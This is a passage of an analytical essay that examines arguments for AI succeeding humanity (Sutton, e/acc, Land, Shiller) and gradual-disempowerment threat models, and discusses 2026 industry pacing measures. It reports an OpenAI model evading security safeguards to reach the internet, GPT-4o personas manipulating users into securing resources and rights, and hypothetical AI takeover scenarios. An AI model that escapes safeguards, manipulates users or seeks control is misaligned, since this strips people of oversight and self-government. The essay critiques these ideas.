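A defender might reply that a virus has no mind, whereas an AI that outcompeted humanity would be highly intelligent. That difference is real, but relying on it means judging worth by intelligence instead of victory. Suppose two AI systems are equally capable, but one deals fairly with people while the other designs the virus, releases it, takes over the power stations and wins. If the second is worse, then winning does not show greater worth even among intelligent competitors.

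### The next stage of the universe

Moravec did describe the arrival of intelligent machines as a contest. In *Mind Children*, he borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that the first things to evolve were clay crystals and that DNA later took over from them. Moravec expected machines to take over from DNA in turn, leaving it "out of a job" after it lost an evolutionary race. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that he was less alarmed by this prospect than many people because he considered the machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". The word "potent" adds only that they would be powerful. His argument therefore relies on kinship, like Hanson's, rather than on the machines' victory, and it has the same weaknesses as Hanson's.

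Richard Sutton bases his version on the history of the cosmos, which he divided into four great stages in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things now give rise to designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents produce intelligent children, for example, but do not know how intelligence works. Designers who did know could change it at will, and their AIs could design further AIs. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

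In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton presents AI as a new stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". This moves from "is" to "ought", but a change can be both cosmic and inevitable without being welcome, as when the Sun eventually grows hot enough to sterilise the Earth. If the new stage would be good, it must be because the designed beings in it would have something valuable, such as understanding or happiness.

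Sutton's stages also fit poorly with praise of competition. He celebrates the end of a period in which copying and selection shaped most of the interesting things in the world, and he expects deliberate construction to take over that role. Anyone who believes that selection made living things better should worry about this transition.

Sutton qualified this view when Patel pressed him. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, so belonging to the family is no reason to give somebody power. Sutton replied that people's feelings about change depend on how good they think the present is, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would want to know what kind of change to expect. By the end, Sutton had agreed that people should try to make the future good and had proposed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.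 An AI that took control against people's wishes would break that condition even if it won decisively.

Sutton also has an argument that does not depend on AI winning. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said at a 2023 conference in Toronto that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that some might deserve to be treated more like citizens. This is a serious point if AIs have interests of their own. But it supports giving them rights alongside humans, and citizens do not usually gain the right to rule by being more capable than their neighbours.

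### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos (Lonsdale, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*), tries to find a direction for history in physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a founding text of his movement that he wrote with bayeslord, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of *dissipative adaptation*. According to this hypothesis, when energy flows through matter, the matter may rearrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn more of it into entropy, roughly energy too spread out to do any work.

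Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe favours whatever does this best. Living things do it well, and more copies of them do more of it, so the two writers regard evolution as a special case of the principle. In their account, intelligence helps creatures find energy faster. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones. The movement aims to accelerate this process and follow the "will of the universe". They expect this to lead beyond biological life.

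England's hypothesis concerns how certain physical systems behave, and physicists have not established that it explains life. Even if it does, the total entropy of the universe will rise whatever people do, so the second law of thermodynamics does not depend on their support, and it does not imply that they should make entropy rise at any particular rate. Turning energy into entropy is also a strange thing to value, since a forest fire does it by releasing in hours the energy that trees took decades to store. The movement's founders seem to sense this difficulty, because the aim changes in their notes. At first they write that the universe favours converting free energy into entropy, but when they state the movement's goal, civilisation converts it into "utility". Utility means usefulness to somebody, and thermodynamics cannot determine who that should be.

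A reader commenting below the notes illustrates the objection with a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. The doctor tells her that her death is the will of the universe and spends the appointment describing, perhaps correctly, how the nitrogen in her body will nourish younger living things.

Jezos and bayeslord also cite Fisher's fundamental theorem to support free competition over central control. They take it to mean that average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness, so a society should preserve variety. Price corrected that reading, and average fitness can fall despite high variance, as it did when defectors spread in the prisoner's dilemma. Variety may well help a society discover new things, as Jezos and bayeslord say, and central planners often lack the information they need. These are good arguments about how to run an economy, and people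 who want humans to stay in charge can accept them.

The authors tell readers not to worry about intelligent "zombies", systems that think but feel nothing, because conscious systems will have an evolutionary advantage over them. They offer no evidence for this. More importantly, this reassurance is inconsistent with the idea that victory is enough, because if a victory by zombies would be worrying, then a winner's worth depends on whether it is conscious.

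### Intelligence as its own justification

The British philosopher Nick Land is credited with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. He also claims that intelligence needs no purpose beyond its own increase. He opposes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares this thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent.

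*Of Machines and Monkeys* (Pollack, 2017) quotes at length from a 2013 essay by Land. Land starts from a premise that Bostrom's supporters accept, that an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself, gather resources, work efficiently and be creative. He adds that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating what were once means. Hunger, for example, evolved because eating keeps animals alive, but people now enjoy fine cooking for its own sake. Land concludes that basic drives like self-protection "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and treats greater intelligence as the most important of them because it improves an agent's ability to do everything else.

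Pollack grants that Land may be right that values such as love and justice spread among humans because they helped genes to spread. But if nature has no purposes that bind us, as Land holds, Pollack argues that it does not require us to maximise intelligence, the value Land prefers, any more than it requires us to pursue other values. People would be free to choose other aims, such as healthy and happy societies or love of their neighbours.

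Land's essay "Will-to-Think" makes a further argument. Philosophers of AI sometimes imagine Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want the killings that would follow. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but may also revise his values in ways he could not foresee until he took it. Land argues that to refuse, Gandhi must trust something above intelligence to tell him what is right. But if he reasons his way to refusal, he is already relying on thought. Land therefore considers refusal self-defeating, and says that the practical question is who will win.

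Gandhi has more than two options, since he could study the pill, look for a safer one or take a smaller dose. He can also trust careful thought and still doubt that this pill would lead him to think well about what matters. Even if he should swallow it, the argument would not extend to an AI that replaces him. A pensioner may want the cleverest possible accountant to look after her savings, but a cleverer embezzler would make her worse off. Forecasting who will win also cannot justify the outcome.

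*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026, restates Land's position with fewer claims about value. It accepts that a paperclip-making genius is possible and that a superintelligence might be indifferent to whether humans survive, but argues that the paperclip maker would probably lose to rivals that valued intelligence directly. As it learned more about the world, it would have to keep translating the everyday notion of a paperclip into new concepts and resist improvements to its own motives, which its rivals would not have to do. The essay also describes possible evidence against this argument, such as capable models that preserve their original goals through large changes in how they understand the world.

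That forecast is testable but uncertain. A reader objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants do not compete with humans for control of the future. If the forecast is right, the universe might avoid filling up with paperclips, but whether it would be a good place would depend on what the winning minds were like and how they treated others.

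### Whether winners tend to be wiser

A defender of competition can accept all of this and still argue that winning is a sign of goodness, even if it isn't what makes something good. Intelligence, cooperation and foresight help competitors win, and they may also help them see what is right. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the moral philosopher Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator. People who begin to justify their conduct to others find it hard to explain why only their own group should count, and may end up caring about far more beings than they intended. A much better reasoner might come to care about even more.

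The orthogonality thesis does not refute this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that an intelligent agent could lack good motives from the much stronger claim that intelligence and good motives have almost no relationship. Bostrom's arguments support the first claim, and the essay accuses people worried about AI of shifting to the second. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* adds that Hume's point is strong for an agent's final goal but seems weak for how the agent pursues it. A machine with an odd goal might still achieve it best through honesty and cooperation.

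But even if intelligence and moral insight are correlated, the winner may be unscrupulous. Suppose 50 equally capable AI systems compete with 50 less capable ones. Of the more capable systems, 40 are scrupulous, compared with 20 of the others, so capability and scruples are correlated, as the defender says. Now suppose that a more capable system always beats a less capable one, and that between two equally capable systems the less scrupulous one wins. The winner will come from the 10 systems that are capable and unscrupulous. If the more scrupulous one wins instead, perhaps because customers trust honest systems, the winner will come from the other 40 capable systems. The defender therefore needs evidence about how scruples affect which of two equally capable systems wins.

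A test of whether winners are morally better would have to measure goodness separately from success, or the argument would be circular. It would also have to distinguish knowing what is right from caring about it, since someone who commits fraud can still pass an ethics exam. Cooperation among equals would prove little, because selfish agents also cooperate with partners who can return a favour or retaliate. A better experiment would be to train many AI systems in competition, then give winners and losers the same chance to profit secretly by harming someone who can't return a favour or retaliate. If the winners refused more often across different kinds of competition, the claim that winning shows greater worth would have real support.

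The existing evidence is thin and mixed. El and Zou's models usually became somewhat less truthful as they learned to win over an audience, though one became both more popular and more accurate, and none of them faced a test of this kind. Rifat reports that Sutton's fellow speaker in Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, said history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. If prehistory counts, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction are a counterexample. Humans are also the clearest case of a highly intelligent species that outcompeted others. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad judge humanity's moral record so poor that they warn that aligning AI with human preferences could itself cause a catastrophe. But people have abolished slavery as well as practised it, which suggests that intelligence makes moral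 progress possible without guaranteeing it.

### Better lives instead of victory

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for replacement without appealing to competition. It proposes that once people can design artificial beings whose lives go significantly better than human lives, and who use resources more efficiently, humanity should let itself die out to make room for them.

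He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, happiness and love, and that designers could leave out human failings. He writes that evolution promoted traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made life pleasant, so people suffer as they age, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly. Designed beings could be wise, caring and permanently healthy.

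Shiller adds the *Future Beneficence Principle* to these assumptions: if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by comparing it to a principle most people already accept, that we should not make ourselves a little richer in ways that leave later generations with much worse lives, such as by heating the climate. A different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have children, so the people who suffer from the warming would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Anyone who still thinks the policy is wrong must care how well future lives go, whoever lives them. Shiller argues that we then also have reason to bring about the better lives when we can.

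Land, energy and materials are limited, and he thinks they would support more well-being if artificial beings had them. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He also allows for a few small human communities, for the sake of diversity.

Shiller's standard differs from the standard of victory. He would see a reason to make way for artificial beings with wonderful lives even if they were too gentle to outcompete anyone, but no reason to make way for unfeeling machines that defeated humanity. Free competition could also frustrate his plan, which depends on designers choosing the successors' traits. If anxious, driven AI systems outperformed contented ones, companies would have a reason to build the anxious ones, and the future would contain the same mismatch between survival and well-being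 that he deplores in humans.

Shiller concedes that we might never know whether artificial minds feel anything, so people could give up their place to minds that feel nothing. His argument also requires that extinction do little harm to people alive today, but many of them would consider having no future grandchildren an enormous loss. He acknowledges that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

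On a view like Shiller's, a contest can at most provide evidence about which beings have better lives, and the strength of that evidence depends on the contest. Suppose a new kind of AI is initially as likely to have good lives as bad ones. If kinds with good lives win 60 percent of their contests and kinds with bad lives win 20 percent, a victory raises the odds of good lives to three to one. If both win 60 percent, a victory does not change the odds. Winning does not make the lives better in either case, and direct evidence about whether the winners are happy would override the contest's result.

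### Why the belief might spread

Selection can also act on the belief that AI should succeed us. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) examines why this belief spreads. A story in which AI succeeds humanity and all is well relieves several tensions that Kulveit identifies: the strain of building something one fears, grief at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, and the conflict between warnings about AI and a habit, learned over centuries, of expecting technology to improve life.

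Some existing views could support such a story. Some people despise humanity as a species of cruel apes, and others extend the fight against racism to prejudice against machines. Kulveit also finds admiration for strength and conquest in the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which adapts lines by Filippo Marinetti, the founder of Futurism and a co-author of the Fascist Manifesto. AI systems may spread the belief too. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can win protection and attention from users, who then have a reason to promote the idea that AIs deserve a share of the future.

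Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to developing advanced AI, and a survey could test this. Even if the survey supported him, the cause would still be unclear, because people who already welcome AI successors may be more likely to work in AI. One reader of the essay doubted that most successionists feel any dread. The reader thought they assume that technology brings progress and never seriously consider the dangers.

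Correctly explaining how a belief spreads does not show that it is false. A drug company's employees have strong motives to believe its new medicine is safe. Their opinion therefore carries less weight, since they might well hold it even if the medicine were unsafe, but only trials can establish whether it is safe. Philosophers use similar reasoning in *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which, as Dale and Saad explain, aim to undermine some of our values by showing how natural selection shaped them. If Kulveit is right, successionism's popularity among some AI researchers is poor evidence for it, but Shiller's argument about future well-being is no stronger or weaker than before.

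The same reasoning works against Kulveit's side. Another reader pointed out that somebody could write a very similar essay about the fear of AI, and Kulveit replied that he has notes towards one. Shiller thinks people resist replacement because they are attached to their own species, which he considers a bias like favouring one's own race or sex. Natural selection would probably have given people that attachment whether or not human survival matters morally. So each side can explain away the other's convictions, and both still have to argue about what is worth preserving.

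Kulveit thinks successionism is false as well as dangerous, and gives some of his reasons in an appendix. He accuses its defenders of arguing only that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen without intervention are good. He also warns against mistaking skill in persuasion for moral insight. Some personas of OpenAI's GPT-4o persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, but he doubts that those personas had made much progress in moral philosophy.

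Kulveit adds that most humans want their children to inherit the future. If he is right, successionism is losing the competition among ideas, and anyone who judges worth by winning would have to count that against it.

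## Whether competition will decide in any case

Even if most people want their children to inherit the future, their wishes count for little if competition will settle the matter anyway. Sutton believes that it will. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four reasons to expect control to pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
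2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. Sutton also listed them in a speech in Shanghai that month and urged his audience to embrace the change "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

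Sutton told Patel that succession was inevitable but could turn out well or badly. His forecast is broad enough to come true if AI systems exterminated humanity, if they governed it kindly, or if people improved their own brains and stayed in charge. So even if he is right that some succession is coming, people can still choose among very different outcomes, and the inevitability of succession gives them no reason to accept a bad one.

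### The four claims behind the forecast

Sutton is right that no world government exists. He told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and that even nation states often seem to him out of control. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball grants that there is no "we" who decides what happens in the world, but points out that humans collectively still run it, since no other species seriously competes with them for resources. Similarly, only English speakers shape the English language, though nobody is in charge of it.

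People can also agree to forbid one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments that disagree about much else have agreed to stop making certain chemicals and weapons. Sutton himself said in Shanghai that AI and human flourishing could both come from "decentralized cooperation". If independent parties can cooperate to build AI, they may also be able to cooperate to limit it, although a limit is harder to maintain because a single defector can undermine it.

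Sutton's prediction that researchers will discover how intelligence works has no date. He does not expect today's large language models to lead to that discovery. He told Patel that they mimic what people say, have no real goals and, unlike squirrels, cannot learn from what happens to them. His forecast could therefore still come true if every current AI company failed, but it is little guide to what will happen this century. It would be consistent with a transfer of control in 2335, after many generations had lived under human government.

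Developers may not need to understand intelligence to build it, since they already sell systems without understanding well how they work. This makes the forecast more plausible, but it weakens one of Sutton's reasons for welcoming the result, that designers would know how their creations worked and could change them at will.

Whether developers stop at human-level intelligence depends on decisions people have yet to make. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence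 than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity indicates only indirectly what a model could do with a bank account or a laboratory, and OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside it. Its rivals don't have to accept the idea. But a leading developer has now publicly proposed a limit, so when Sutton claims that nobody will stop, he is in effect predicting that such proposals will fail.

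His claim that power flows to the most intelligent fits the history of species better than the history of people. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees' forests, but among humans, ministers routinely give orders to cleverer advisers because elections and laws gave the ministers their authority. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, did not gain control of the world. These cases are only limited reassurance, because a superintelligence might surpass people by much more than von Neumann surpassed his colleagues. But they do show that intelligence doesn't bring power by itself. An AI would have to seize money and authority, or people would have to hand them over.

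### How control could pass without a decision

Ball's imaginary company, whose human managers only slow its AI systems down, illustrates how people might hand over power without deciding to. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he points out that this could happen even if no AI rebelled and no owner wanted humans out of power. As more firms do the same, the market may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Humans might still go to work, but as a kind of play-acting, and Ball compares them to passengers in a very nice car who have no say in where it is going.

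Ball uses the term "silent consensus" for the belief that control will more or less inevitably pass to advanced AI. Some who hold this belief welcome the prospect, while others sincerely oppose it but cannot describe a plausible alternative. Ball rejects the belief, though he admits that it is difficult to explain how humans could stay in control alongside vastly superior machines.

Mowshowitz collected reactions from the industry in *Being Against Handoverism*. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike disavowed the consensus. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that organisations end up hastening AI's arrival and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. Teslo reported that some people who build AI want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

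Competing companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer all of them slowing down to none doing so, and still lose by slowing down alone. In that case, the outcome is inevitable only while each company acts independently. A government that could bind all of them, or an agreement they trusted, would change it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to all of society. They think economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because these systems could not function without people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People earn wages and spend them, so businesses have a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and businesses have much less reason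 to make what they want.

Besides AI's speed and low cost, other pressures push firms in this direction. Employers must pay a minimum wage and payroll taxes for human workers, but nothing comparable for AI systems. Workers and firms also have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes human workers easier to replace.

Culture has also depended on people because an idea that badly harmed its holders tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an idea in circulation without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and companies trained later models on data that included those posts. With a few lines of prompting,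 unrelated models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 would then behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, but the behaviour had spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily neglect their people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to be able to do the same. Such a government could also replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines that might not.

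These systems may not keep one another in check. If the state supported people who had lost their wages, they would come to rely on it for income at the same time as it stopped needing them for tax revenue. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend part of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild result, in which people are rich but have little influence, from an extreme one, in which machines bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford to live.

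David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the argument more bluntly in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. He expects politicians of every party to promise to keep humans in charge and then break the promise, because competition with other countries will leave them little choice. His personal estimate is a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

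Wiblin objected that if humans own the AI systems, all the profits will still flow to humans. Duvenaud compared these owners to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Human owners of a machine economy might be in a similar position, holding legal title to something they no longer understood or ran. He conceded that he had no conclusive argument that they would lose everything, and that people might keep collecting a small share forever.

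The claim that states look after people only because they need them also seems too strong. Most rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, though pensioners do vote and have relatives who work. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one after the oil made it very rich. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income if they are already in place. Duvenaud's advice is consistent with this, since he wants to improve methods of governing, forecasting and coordinating before people lose their economic value, while governments still have to listen to them.

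*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is reasonable if nobody intervenes, but it leaves open whether somebody will. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome, but that it is still possible to intervene.

### How a small advantage adds up

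An invented example illustrates how fast market pressure might work and what could stop it. Suppose that firms without human supervision start with 1 percent of a market and grow by 30 percent a year, while supervised firms grow by 10 percent. The ratio of unsupervised to supervised business starts at 1 to 99, and each year it rises by a factor of 1.30/1.10, or about 1.18. The two sides are equal when

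(1/99) × (1.30/1.10)ᵗ = 1, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.10) ≈ 27.5 years.

This is the same process by which a fast strain of bacteria takes over a culture. The time it takes depends on the gap between the growth rates:

| Growth of unsupervised firms | Growth of supervised firms | Years until unsupervised firms have half the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10% | 27.5 |
| 20% | 10% | 53 |
| 6% | 4% | 241 |
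| 10% | 10% | never |

In the fastest case, unsupervised firms have only 5 percent of the market after ten years and 22 percent after twenty. A government that waited to act until these firms were common would have about seven years left before they held half the market.

A levy on unsupervised firms, or a rule requiring them to employ human supervisors, could produce the result in the last row if it removed their whole advantage. Their share would then stay where it was when the measure took effect, without a ban on AI or cleverer human managers. Even a measure that removed only half the advantage would nearly double the time, from 27.5 years to 53.

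Kulveit and colleagues discuss both kinds of measure, including a tax on AI revenues to help pay for human participation, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the most powerful. Suppose the market in the example consists of two equally large countries and only one imposes the levy. Unsupervised firms then reach half of the combined market after about 32 years, only about four years later than with no levy.

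The growth rates could also change. Unsupervised firms might lose some of their advantage once they mainly compete with one another. But they would have more money for lobbying as they grew, so a levy that was politically possible when they held 5 percent of the market might be impossible at 40 percent.

### The record of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a prominent pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. As the prisoner's dilemma predicts, the company was still willing to pause, but only when pausing would not make it lose the race.

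By August, the leading companies had slowed down anyway. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must stay behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same, though people were discussing government vetting of new models, an industry standards body and "pacing the frontier".

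Amodei (2026) took up that phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

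Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto concludes that no slowdown will happen.

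OpenAI still halted training of its most powerful models that month after one of them got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages companies to accept outside scrutiny. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. None of these agreements limits how fast AI is developed, and a company can abandon the accord without breaking any law. But Trump, who had just refused to slow AI down, did accept that the companies building it need watching.

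The most recent steps came on 30 November, the day OpenAI proposed its limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November until January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models.

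*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on what is lost by the delay. He writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The 14-day wait is a smaller loss. A company that trained three such models a year would lose at most six weeks of research with them.

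Unlike OpenAI's halt in September, the delay did not follow an incident, so it is better evidence that a company can choose caution before something goes wrong, even in a close race. But the delay is short, and Anthropic alone decided on it and can end it. OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and said that its own halt had come at a "real competitive cost". Companies in that position can take turns pausing for a few weeks, but it is hard to see how any could pause for years.

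Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He hopes instead that competition can reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says the companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, selection among AI companies can favour safety, as Boudry and Friederich argued it did among airlines.

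The evidence for this is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates name a practice only to seem a good fit. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, so it draws them into a faster race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

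All these measures apply to the handful of companies that develop the most capable models. They have made Sutton's claim that nobody will stop short of superintelligence somewhat less certain. They have much less effect on the process Ball describes, which takes place in ordinary firms. A six-week delay at Anthropic doesn't affect a haulage company that replaces its managers with AI already on the market. Slower development of the most capable models gives legislators more time to consider a levy or a rule on supervision, but they still have to pass one.

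### Two older cases

Scientists and governments have held back other technologies, with mixed results. In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the products might spread disease. Biologists held off until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The American government issued guidelines the next year and relaxed them as researchers gained experience.

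This is close to what Amodei means by pacing, and it worked without a world government. But the pause lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed, so nobody gave up much money by waiting, whereas AI developers are giving up far more.

Biological weapons are a harder case, because rival states wanted them. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and a 1972 treaty banned them. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it and then secretly build up an enormous programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

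Embedded evaluators would make cheating harder for AI laboratories, and the safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how far companies have automated AI development. For the rest of the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Those figures would be harder to collect than a count of the chips in a data centre, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether the manager who signs off an AI's decisions still reads them.

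## The case for putting human survival first

Governments and companies may still be able to keep AI from taking control, but they need a reason to try. People who oppose a handover often say that human survival or self-government comes "first". They can mean different things by this, some much easier to defend than others.

### A veto, a weight or a burden of proof

The strictest version is an absolute veto, under which no benefit could justify any risk of human extinction or of humans losing control. Nobody could obey it, because almost every policy carries some risk, so even a government that accepted the veto could only choose the smaller one. A government that permits advanced AI may lose control of it, but banning it would give up whatever help it might have offered against a pandemic.

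A weaker version gives human interests extra weight. Someone who counts human losses ten times as heavily as gains to AI systems would refuse to let humanity make way for an AI civilisation nine times as valuable, but would agree if it were eleven times as valuable. This version at least allows a decision, though it is hard to justify a weight of ten rather than two or a thousand.

Human survival could also come first as a presumption, like innocence in a criminal trial. Courts presume innocence because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Likewise, humans would stay in charge unless advocates of a handover proved their case. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) argues along these lines, though he once believed humans were a stepping stone to machines. He says replacement could be right only if humanity were inferior,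 unworthy and irredeemable, and asks who has the authority to judge that.

Those conditions require too much of the other side. Shiller wants humanity to make way for beings with better lives, but he doesn't call anyone unworthy. It is more reasonable to ask for strong evidence before an irreversible step. How strong it must be depends on what humans would lose, and people who put humanity first describe that loss in several ways.

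### Loyalty to one's own kind

When Page accused Musk of speciesism for siding with humanity, he used a term that Peter Singer had made popular. *Science and Speciesism* traces the charge to the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whatever species has them. Under this principle, if a pig and a child feel the same pain, their pain matters equally, and the same would be true for an AI that could suffer.

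The English philosopher Bernard Williams answered this charge in *The Human Prejudice*. He rejects the old belief that humans have a special importance in the universe, but he doesn't conclude that they are unimportant, because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be either. In his view, people who rescue humans before other animals need only believe that humans matter more to them.

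Many philosophers would rather give special weight to properties such as rationality or self-awareness, whatever species has them. Williams replies, as Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, that if those properties count because people value them, then being human counts too, since people also value that. If they count because the universe is simply better for containing rational beings, the critic has brought back the cosmic point of view. In his own summary, in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says the critics are trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

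He also thinks that loyalty to humanity works differently from racism. Racists who try to justify themselves usually cite false claims, such as supposed differences in intelligence. But people who hear that a human being is inside a burning building send help without asking for any other fact about that person.

One philosopher who opposed Williams's view had long assumed that he must have good arguments for it, but recalls in the reminiscence *Bernard Williams* that the essay was "a profound disappointment". Ned Hettinger objects more specifically, in his online teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, that critics of speciesism do not need a cosmic point of view either, since a person can judge from an entirely human standpoint that suffering is bad, whoever feels it. He also asks which group loyalties are acceptable and why, since loyalty to a group can be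 admirable or vicious.

Williams knew that ethnic loyalty often comes with lies and violence. One way to answer Hettinger is to distinguish between looking after one's own group and harming others for its benefit. A mother may spend her savings on her own children's education but may not burn down another school to improve their chances. By that standard, loyalty would allow humans to refuse to make way for AI, but not to torment AI systems that can feel.

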